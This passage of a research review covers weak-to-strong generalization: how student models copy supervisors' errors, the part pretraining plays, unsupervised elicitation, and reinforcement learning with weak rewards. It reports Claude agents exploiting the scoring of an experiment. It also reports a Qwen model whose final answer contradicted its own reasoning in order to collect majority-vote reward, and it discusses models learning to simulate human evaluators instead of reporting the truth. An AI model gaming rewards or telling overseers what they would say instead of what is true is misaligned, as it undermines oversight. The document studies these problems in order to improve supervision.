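The student drops the same part of the supervisor's answer in both cases, but that part was correct in the first case and a mistake in the second. The inputs, the weak labels and the student are identical, so only correct labels can distinguish the two cases. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors does not have to grow with the size of the student's representation.

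### When copying is trivial

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's label to every question, presented it as an opinion, and asked what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels by copying them from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

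These students had the same pretraining as before, so they had the same concepts to draw on. The result is strong evidence that having the right concept is not enough if another concept fits the labels better and is just as easy to use. However, the test exaggerates the danger, because a model with a human supervisor would have to predict the person's verdict, which is harder than reading it.

A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still encode the right answer. Burns and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on biased labels produced very biased answers, even though a linear probe could recover the intended concept well from the network.

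### Copying during training

With ordinary weak labels, copying tends to increase as training continues. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell. The fall began well before the student had seen every training example once, so it was learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising particular examples.

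On the language tasks, stopping each student at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. For reward modelling, the gain would have been about 5 points. Burns and colleagues call stopping this way "cheating" because finding the best point requires correct answers.

A student with unlimited weak labels can be expected to imitate its supervisor perfectly only if it can express all of the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* likewise derives one regime in which more weak labels hurt and another, with a wide enough student network, in which they help.

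Agreement between student and supervisor is another measure of copying. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that was always right would agree with it on only those 70. If another student agrees with it on 66 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 it got wrong, that student's agreement is 84% and its accuracy is 78%. The student is more accurate than its supervisor even though it copies more than half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found this general pattern on all their tasks, with agreement often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

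### Why larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that the larger the student, the less often it agreed with the supervisor's errors, even though larger students can express more complicated patterns and so might be expected to copy more faithfully. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

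The finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's errors is weaker evidence than it first appears. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label has given the right answer, so copying fewer errors is the same as getting more of those questions right. Larger students could do this because the errors are hard to predict or because the right answers are easier for larger models to use. Only the first explanation concerns the ability to imitate.

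Under either explanation, the same trend might not hold with human supervision. Pretraining trains every language model to predict text that people wrote, but it did not explicitly train the students to predict small models. A larger model generally predicts human text better, so its concept of what a person would say may improve along with its concept of what is true.

Imitating a less informed person also requires a model to leave out what it knows. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this with fictional characters. The prompt contained speech that a character could not hear or understand, and the model had to answer as that character. Eleven open-weight models used the hidden content about 70 percentage points more often than a guessing baseline, although most could correctly state what the character perceived.

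Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, though their success sometimes depended on the prompt's format. A combination of format changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21 points. Zhang studied role-play without training on labels, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests strong models can often simulate someone who knows less than they do, and training on that person's labels might make them do so more reliably.

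### Errors that both models share

A student may agree with a wrong label because it would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. They then trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models were before this training, the less the student gained from it, with a correlation of −0.85. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35. They note that they have not shown similarity to be the cause, because they could not make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

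Each student was also compared with a copy of the same model trained on correct answers. When the copy was right and the supervisor was wrong, the student gave the right answer 71.9% of the time. In the other 28% or so of cases, the student shared its supervisor's mistake, which better labels would have prevented.

On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor. Some of it may be chance, since two fine-tuned copies of a model are unlikely to fail on exactly the same questions. But if part of it is real learning, weak labels add knowledge as well as bring out what the student learned in pretraining, and a student trained to ignore its supervisor would miss some of that added knowledge.

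Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Pretraining on similar text is one plausible reason, but the analysis does not establish it. The trend was also stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. The supervisors and students in the OpenAI experiments had the same pretraining data, so they may have shared unusually many errors. In this respect, the experiments may understate what a student could gain from a more independent supervisor. A human supervisor is not fully independent either, because the student learned from human writing.

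### Spurious correlations

Some of a supervisor's errors come from relying on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In the image dataset Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier that relies on the background will fail on the minority of birds whose background doesn't match their type.

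*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses students that separate the object from the background more cleanly than their supervisors do, an advantage it attributes to better pretraining. In the paper's theory, such a student is guaranteed to outperform its supervisor if it has enough weak labels and if minority examples are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the student can do worse than its supervisor however many weak labels it has.

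In the simplest case, where the two models encode the background in unrelated ways, the errors due to the spurious correlation are proportional to

$$(\eta_{\text{test}} - \eta_{\text{sup}})^2 \text{ for the supervisor,} \qquad (\eta_{\text{stu}} - \eta_{\text{sup}})^2 \text{ for the student.}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of minority examples in a dataset. If it is 50% in the test data, 40% in the supervisor's training data and 10% in the student's, the supervisor's term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student makes fewer errors from other causes, so it does worse than the supervisor overall only if the two groups differ enough.

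The theory makes a surprising prediction that if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, giving the student balanced data can reduce its gain. Liu and colleagues observed this on four image datasets, using pretrained vision models and training only the final layer. Students outperformed their supervisors on average when their images had the same imbalance as the supervisors', but the gain shrank as the students' images became more balanced. A cleaner pretrained representation was therefore not enough to stop students from copying systematic errors, even on balanced images that should have made those errors easier to detect.

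### Ways to reduce copying

Early stopping works less well without correct answers. Developers can stop training when the student best matches the weak labels on held-out questions, but on language tasks this gives only about a third of the 15-point improvement possible with correct answers. Agreement with the weak labels may keep improving while accuracy falls, because the student is learning to predict the supervisor's errors even on new questions.

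The confidence loss makes the student agree less with its supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor gets wrong. Burns and colleagues found that, in a handful of cases, the student answered correctly more often than it agreed with its training labels. The loss also made the performance of students with much weaker supervisors depend less on when training stopped. The loss still depends on the student's own answers being better than the labels.

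EleutherAI tried several other ways of relying more on the student's own representations. The group removed the 10% of weak labels that differed most from the predictions of a probe on the strong model. It also replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions, or with those of an already trained student, and trained a new copy of the model. None consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly all of its 8-billion-parameter student's knowledge about these tasks. It also warns that many rounds of relabelling might make a student converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

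Liu and colleagues had more success with images. They retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. But when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the selection tended to remove minority images, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the closer match between the two datasets. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss without the selection step on language tasks and found no benefit.

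Two proposals use the strong model's knowledge differently. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate function on a model's internal activity to decide which weak labels to trust. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it the quality of each, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This approach uses the model's ability to simulate its evaluators, but it depends on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator better than any it trained with.

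General regularisation, which penalises complicated or large changes to a network, helps when the truth is the simpler concept for the student to use, but the human simulator may be simpler. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions to the diamond problem, considers cases in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the network's own representation. In those cases, a complexity penalty would favour the simulator.

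One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, on the theory that a direct translator draws on more information than a simulator. The review gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the network's internal state only as a source of random numbers. The reporter could use these numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would be hard to predict, but they would still reflect only what a person could infer from the camera.

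## What do experiments show about the part pretraining plays?

If weak labels bring out concepts that a model formed in pretraining, a student with little pretraining should gain little from them. The most direct test is to train copies of one network, taken from different stages of pretraining, on the same weak labels. Researchers have also tried making a concept more salient before the weak training, choosing tasks whose answers were not in the pretraining data, and leaving out the supervisor.

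### One network at many stages of pretraining

Yao and colleagues tested this directly on two open language models of about seven billion parameters each, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. The developers of both had published checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during pretraining, and the team used 154 from Pythia and 317 from OLMo. A one-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied the weak labels. Each student had to predict which of two chatbot responses was better, judging helpfulness in one dataset and harmlessness in another. It trained for one pass on 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons, and the team repeated the training with five random seeds.

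In both model families and on both datasets, students from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. With later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the supervisor's, then levelled off and fluctuated for the rest of pretraining. Network size and architecture cannot explain the change because they were the same at every checkpoint.

For Pythia, Yao and colleagues place the period of failure at roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start of pretraining, so the fifteenth comes after only 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, or about 3%. These students apparently acquired what they needed to outperform a one-billion-parameter supervisor very early in pretraining.

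### Would the early checkpoints have failed with correct labels too?

A student from an early checkpoint might fail because the supervisor's errors misled it. It might also fail because it knew so little that it could not have learned the task from 4,000 labels of any quality. These invented accuracies show why the student's score alone can't separate the two explanations:

| Checkpoint | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling |
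|---|---|---|---|
| Early, knows too little | 65% | 55% | 56% |
| Early, misled by weak labels | 65% | 55% | 72% |
| Late | 65% | 69% | 72% |

In the top row, the larger model is worse than its supervisor even after training on correct labels, so there is no gap to recover. That result would mean that pretraining matters because it makes the larger model good at the task, and we would learn little about how students correct errors. The middle row would be much stronger evidence that error correction itself depends on pretraining.

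Yao and colleagues trained strong models on correct labels (strong ceilings), but their plots across checkpoints compare the student only with the supervisor. Their theory suggests that the early students would have failed on correct labels too, since their theorem about random starting points predicts that failure for a student without a warm start. The plots also show the supervisor's accuracy as a fixed line, so the early students were presumably compared with a small model that had finished pretraining on far more text than they had seen. If models are judged by the quality of their representations, as Charikar and colleagues recommend, the early seven-billion-parameter checkpoints may have been weaker than their supervisor.

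The study shows that seven-billion-parameter language models need some pretraining before they can outperform a supervisor on these tasks with this much data. Attributing more than that to elicitation would require the performance gap recovered (PGR) at each checkpoint. If the student began to recover a steady share of the gap as soon as the ceiling passed the supervisor, pretraining would mainly be improving what the model could do with any labels. If the student took many more checkpoints to do so, correcting the supervisor's errors would require more pretraining than learning the task does.

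### Do clearer concepts predict better students?

Yao and colleagues also used correct labels to train linear probes on the last layer of each checkpoint. They measured how well a checkpoint's probe accuracy predicted the accuracy of the student trained from it, and how well the checkpoint's evaluation loss, a general measure of how well it predicts text, did the same. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. For the probes, it covers the first 50 checkpoints.

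| Model and task | R² from probe accuracy | R² from evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three cases and about as good in the fourth. This supports the view that a student needs to represent the particular concept clearly, not just be a better language model overall.

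The ceiling problem remains because a probe fitted with correct labels is a simple kind of strong ceiling. The correlation therefore partly reflects that students do better when their network could have done better anyway. Both quantities also rise early in pretraining and then level off, which would produce a correlation even if neither influenced the other. For OLMo on harmlessness, an R² of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, but the rank correlation across checkpoints is only 0.39, so a few very poor early checkpoints may account for much of the fit.

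How closely the two measurements are related also depends on how the students were trained, which the paper leaves unclear. Its main text describes a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, while its appendix describes fine-tuning the students. If the network was frozen, each student was itself a linear probe trained on weak labels, so it would be unsurprising that a probe trained on correct labels predicted the student's accuracy.

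Yao and colleagues tested language models mainly on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and they leave mathematical reasoning and code to later work. They relate their findings to a theory by Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025). As they summarise it, the structure of the representations a model acquires in pretraining determines whether the model corrects its supervisor's errors or repeats them. The theory agrees with the probe results, but a ceiling is still needed at each checkpoint.

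### Making a concept more salient

Several experiments by Burns and colleagues concern how accessible the results of pretraining are, though none varied the amount of pretraining. In one, they froze both the supervisor and the student and trained only a new linear classifier on top of each. Weak labels produced gains broadly like those from full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning gave better results overall. The frozen students could use only features from pretraining, so those features were enough for a gain. The experiment doesn't settle why the students disagreed with their supervisors' errors, since a linear classifier may be unable to reproduce some of them.

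In the probe experiment, fine-tuning the network on weak labels raised the probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%. This closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on correct labels, even though only the probe was trained on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way, so such students encode more accurate answers than they output.

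Weak labels might have raised accuracy to 78% by making an existing concept easier for the probe to read, or by teaching the network part of the task, since most of them were right. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but repeating it on early checkpoints could. If weak labels improved the probe just as much in a network that had learned very little, the second explanation would be better. Burns and colleagues also probed only the final layer, so 72% may understate what the base model encoded.

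Burns and colleagues came closer to changing pretraining itself in their reward modelling experiment. Before finetuning the strong model on weak labels, they further trained it to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, including all the candidate responses, good and bad, without any information about which ones people had preferred. Earlier research had found that training a language model to predict the text of online reviews makes sentiment salient in the model, and the team hoped for a similar effect.

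When the team then trained this model on weak labels, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points from its usual level of about 10%. The ceiling model had the same extra training and also improved, so the student recovered a larger share of the gap even with a higher ceiling. When the team also stopped training at the point of highest accuracy, which can only be found using correct answers, PGR reached about 30–40%, comparable to the results on the language tasks and chess.

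The extra stage used the same objective as pretraining, on text closer to the task, so it is good evidence that relevant pretraining increases what weak labels can bring out. But Burns and colleagues did not measure whether the concept of a preferred response had become more salient, and people or stronger models may have written some of the responses. The student may have learned what good responses look like from unlabeled examples of them.

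Prompting the largest students with five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better, but it worked poorly for smaller students. The largest students therefore gained little more from a whole dataset of weak labels than from five examples, as one would expect if the labels only indicate which task to do. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still usually beat prompting, so five examples did not bring out everything the students could do.

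### Pretraining leakage

All these language models were pretrained on a very large amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that this writing included, in some form, simple science questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their datasets. Other tasks may have appeared as questions on online forums or with slightly different wording. A student model might therefore outperform its supervisor because its pretraining data already contained examples of people doing the task well. Burns and colleagues call this problem *pretraining leakage*.

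Leakage is consistent with the elicitation account, because a model that recalls an answer it read in pretraining is still using knowledge it already had. But leakage makes the experiments less informative about superhuman systems, because nobody will have written down examples of abilities that no person has. Such abilities may be mostly latent, acquired through reinforcement learning or self-supervised learning (training that needs no human labels, such as predicting hidden parts of the data) rather than by imitating people. Burns and colleagues warn that these abilities will be harder to elicit, but this is an intuition that they do not test with reinforcement learning.

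They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work best when the model assigns a high probability to the task appearing in text. If so, the success of prompting with five weakly labelled examples may be among the results that leakage inflates most.

### Chess: strong play in the pretraining data

For chess, the leakage is partly known. The chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. The puzzles used the same format, with each position given as the list of moves leading up to it. The models had therefore seen a lot of competent play in almost exactly the form of the test. But the players in those games did not always choose the best move, which a puzzle requires.

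The chess results are evidence of leakage, but also evidence that examples of strong performance in pretraining don't always make an ability easy to elicit. PGR fell as the student models got larger, and some students ended up worse than their own base model. Weak labels can evidently hide or damage an ability that pretraining has already produced.

Another experiment shows that the labels were at least part of the problem. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the weakest supervisor and the largest student. The smallest model labelled puzzles for the next one up, which labelled a new set for the next, and so on. With this method, which they call bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The final students had the same pretraining as before, so better intermediate labels brought out more of what they had learned in it. The method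 helped only slightly in early tests on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

The work in which Claude agents searched for better methods leads to a similar conclusion for language tasks. The student was always Qwen 3-4B-Base, a model with pretraining only, and the supervisor was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat. Anthropic reports that the agents closed almost the entire gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, while human researchers had closed less than a quarter of it. The student received no additional pretraining, so a low PGR under one method is poor evidence that a student lacks the relevant concept. The agents' result calls for some caution, because Anthropic also found them exploiting the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. The project also did not compare students with more and less pretraining, so it cannot show how much pretraining contributed to the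 final result.

### Image networks that had never seen a class label

Burns and colleagues designed one experiment to avoid leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used networks trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The task was to name the main object in a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They froze the DINO networks and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's answers for 40,000 images. They then tested the classifiers on another 10,000 images.

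| DINO network | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet. They could not have been recalling the names of the objects, because the DINO networks were pretrained without class labels. Pretraining had taught them to distinguish images. Over 40% of AlexNet's labels were wrong, going by the accuracy in the table, but the labels were still good enough to teach the students names for many of those distinctions. This is the paper's best evidence that weak labels can elicit latent concepts as well as remembered answers.

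The better network gained more, 7.6 percentage points against 4.1, but recovered a smaller share of its gap because its better representation raised the ceiling more than it raised the student's performance.

The DINO networks' training still involved some human guidance. The networks learned from ImageNet's photographs without the labels, but people had collected those photographs to illustrate the same categories used in the test. Categories may be unusually easy to find in a collection built around them. A superhuman ability might be harder to find if no one had built a dataset around it.

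The experiment also lacks a comparison with the same networks before pretraining. A linear classifier may be unable to copy all of AlexNet's errors, so some of the gain could come from the classifier's limits rather than the quality of DINO's concepts. The result shows that pretraining without labels can be enough for weak-to-strong generalization, but not that pretraining is necessary. The experiment also doesn't directly test concepts learned from reward.

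### Elicitation without any supervisor

If weak labels do no more than indicate a concept the model already has, the model might be able to find that concept without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method that has a pretrained model label its own training data. They call it internal coherence maximization. It searches for the set of labels $D$ that gets the highest score

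$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is the set of other labelled examples. The sum is high when the model can confidently predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept that the model has learned. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct. Without this term, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

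The search begins with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. It then picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label given the other labelled examples, repairs any contradictions, and either keeps or rejects the change. It can also relabel earlier examples. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

A model trained this way judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, the accuracies were 90.9% and 92.0%. For judging chatbot responses, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from crowd workers.

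The TruthfulQA result is relevant to the fear that models will learn to say what people would say. Popular misconceptions also form a coherent pattern that a language model could predict, but the search mostly arrived at the truth. The truth was apparently more salient than the misconceptions for this model and these questions.

The random starting labels had little influence. When Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search corrected them. The concept must therefore have come mainly from the model and from the wording of the task, which asked whether a claim was true. The method also worked better with a more capable model. On TruthfulQA, it did somewhat worse than training on correct labels when the Llama model had 8 billion parameters, but about as well when it had 70 billion.

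*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the pretrained model matters. It treats the model as a prior, an initial estimate of which sets of answers are plausible, and favours the set that has the highest probability as a whole under that prior. The paper argues that a pretrained language model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data. On this view, a model with less pretraining would be a less reliable guide to which answers belong together.

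Wen and colleagues also tested whether pretrained models just tolerate wrong labels. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the labels from their search. Llama models prompted with the search's labels did substantially better than those prompted with the randomly flipped ones. Burns and colleagues found that random errors are easier to overcome than patterned ones, but the patterns in the two studies have different sources. A supervisor's errors can lead the student to make mistakes it would not otherwise have made. The errors in the search's labels come from the student's own understanding of the task, so they are easy for it to learn, and the labels as a whole still clearly fit one concept.

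Leakage is a concern here too, because Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's pretraining data, which is not public, contained the test questions. They point to an experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet with production data that was certainly not in its pretraining. They had the base model label 5,000 pairs of responses, used the labels to train a reward model, and used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, not from known correct answers. Although the model had not seen these conversations, it may still have learned the relevant concepts in pretraining, because human text contains many discussions of what is helpful or harmful.

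Another of their tasks makes leakage of human performance less likely, because people are bad at it. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify the one by the man. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Pretraining text is unlikely to have contained many examples of people doing this well, though it could have contained the blogs themselves and details about who wrote them. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels, which were only 53.8% accurate on the training examples, worked less well than the unsupervised method.

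The method fails when nothing in the task points to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues constructed pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter language model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", so it had the concept it needed, but nothing linked that concept to quality. Labels from even a fairly inaccurate supervisor could have supplied that link, provided that the supervisor's errors did not suggest some other preference more strongly.

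## Does reinforcement learning after pretraining rely on the same concepts?

Burns and colleagues warned that abilities learned through reinforcement learning may be harder to elicit. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are the natural place to look for such abilities because developers give them a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. If that training mostly strengthens what pretraining produced, a reasoning model still relies mainly on concepts from pretraining, however long the reinforcement learning lasted. If it builds new concepts, the elicitation account applies to less of what the model can do.

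### How checked answers become rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests instead. The check needs no human raters or reward model, but a correct solution may earn no reward because the model wrote the answer in an unexpected format (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

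A popular version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempt $i$ more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on the model already succeeding some of the time.

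### Share of compute and source of concepts

A developer could use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining and still have a model whose concepts came almost entirely from pretraining. This is possible because most of the computation in RLVR goes into generating attempts, and each attempt provides very little information from outside the model.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used training runs of 496 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 64 problems. That makes 253,952 attempts, or up to 520 million generated tokens (words or pieces of words) at their usual length limit. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the rewards for a whole run fit in about 32 kilobytes, about as much as 5,000 words of plain text. A run 10,000 times as long would generate up to 5 trillion tokens, comparable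 to the 9 trillion on which Meta pretrained the Llama models in the study. Its rewards would carry at most about 320 megabytes of information, while the pretraining text would take up roughly 36 terabytes at four characters a token.

This comparison gives reason for doubt, but it isn't proof. A few hundred megabytes could specify many new concepts if training used them well, and a program can learn a board game from wins and losses, which provide no richer feedback per game. The share of compute doesn't show where the concepts came from, so researchers have to look at what changed in the network or in its behaviour.

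The few studies that look inside networks mostly find that reinforcement learning reuses features the base model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which answers a model outputs, not how the network represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also finds a core of reasoning features that exist in the base model and grow stronger. But it identifies 13 others, which it describes as built from scratch, whose scores for involvement in reasoning start near zero and rise steadily during training. A score near zero may only mean that the base model didn't use the feature for reasoning, so some of the 13 could have existed before the training.

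### Few examples, wrong answers and no answers

Rahman and colleagues studied when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still works despite poor supervision. They compared Alibaba's Qwen models with Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. The Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, and the Qwen2.5-Math versions on a further trillion tokens of mathematics. The team used model family as a stand-in for how well pretraining had prepared a model for the task. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts.

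The first condition was scarce data, with as few as eight training problems. The team recorded when each run's average reward first came within 1% of its maximum, a point they call *saturation*. This table shows when the runs with eight problems saturated, and how much scores on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, had improved by saturation in the mathematics run.

| Model | Saturation, mathematics | Saturation, science | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
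|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | update 302 | update 268 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | update 170 | update 161 | 32.1 or 42.6 (the paper gives both) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | update 55 | update 61 | 10.8 |

Llama learned to answer its eight training problems correctly much faster than the Qwen models, but improved less on other problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising answers. Once it answered correctly on nearly every attempt, the advantages were close to zero, which left little to learn from. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalize well, while the number of problems hardly mattered for Qwen on mathematics. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters also saturated sooner and depended more on the amount of data.

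In the second condition, the team replaced the correct answer to each of a chosen share of problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with an uncorrupted answer key. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains at 70%. Llama on those subjects and Qwen on graph puzzles did worse once 50% of the answers were wrong. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same at every level of corruption, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

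This condition is the closest to weak labels, and its errors are systematic because each corrupted answer is, by design, the mistake the model was most inclined to make. Burns and colleagues found that students tend to copy systematic errors, so it is surprising that Qwen improved despite them. But Rahman and colleagues measured improvement on benchmarks, not whether the student became more accurate than its supervisor, so their result is more about learning from flawed rewards than about weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense.

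The third condition removed the answer key and tested two substitute rewards. The first was the model's own certainty, and training on it eventually led to collapse in every setting. The second was agreement with the majority of 16 attempts. Only the Qwen2.5-Math models improved with this reward, although Qwen2.5-3B did improve on science for a while before it learned to give the same answer to every question. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

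The coherence search by Wen and colleagues needed a penalty for contradictions to prevent the same failure. Agreement is useful evidence only while the model's answers depend on the question.

### Faithful reasoning

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama saturated early even though its solutions to the training problems were more varied than Qwen's. On mathematics, Llama lacked *faithful* reasoning, in which the written steps are consistent with the final answer and sufficient to justify it. Many of its correct answers came after steps that did not support them.

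OpenAI's o3 judged faithfulness on 16 attempts at each of eight problems for every checkpoint tested. In a small sample, two other models agreed fairly well with its judgements. Faithfulness alone did not separate good learners from poor ones in every subject. All the models scored high on science, and the Qwen and Llama models scored about the same on graph puzzles. The variety of a model's *faithful* solutions matched the results in all three subjects, but with so few models it is hard to tell whether this measure is a real predictor or just happens to fit.

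### Making Llama learn from weak rewards

The team then varied the training that came before reinforcement learning and kept the architecture fixed. They started from Llama3.2-3B-Base and continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned two versions of each model, the original and the further pretrained one, on 43,500 mathematics problems. One version learned from full reasoning followed by the solution, and the other learned from the solution alone. They then trained all of these models, along with Meta's own instruction-tuned version, with reinforcement learning under the three weak conditions.

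| Preparation | Eight problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction tuning | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Solutions only | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Full reasoning | modest gain | modest gain | no clear gain |
| Further pretraining, solutions only | little or no gain | little or no gain | modest gain |
| Further pretraining, full reasoning | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

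Further pretraining and reasoning examples together made Llama generalize in all three conditions. The combination also delayed saturation and produced the most faithful reasoning. The amount of computation doesn't explain the difference, because the further pretrained model that learned only from solutions had almost as much training and mostly failed.

This is good evidence that what a model learned before reinforcement learning determines whether weak rewards help it. It is weaker evidence for pretraining in particular, since the necessary step was fine-tuning on worked reasoning. It also does not prove that faithfulness caused the improvement, because the same examples taught Llama to write long solutions and showed it correct methods. If the reward has levelled off and benchmark scores are flat, Rahman and colleagues advise using compute for better preparation rather than more reinforcement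 learning.

### Does the training create abilities?

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, to test whether RLVR gives a model a new ability or makes it use an old one more often. Average accuracy can't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. After training, it solves eight of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises to 48%, while its pass@100 falls to 80%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve two of the problems.

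Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k$ = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

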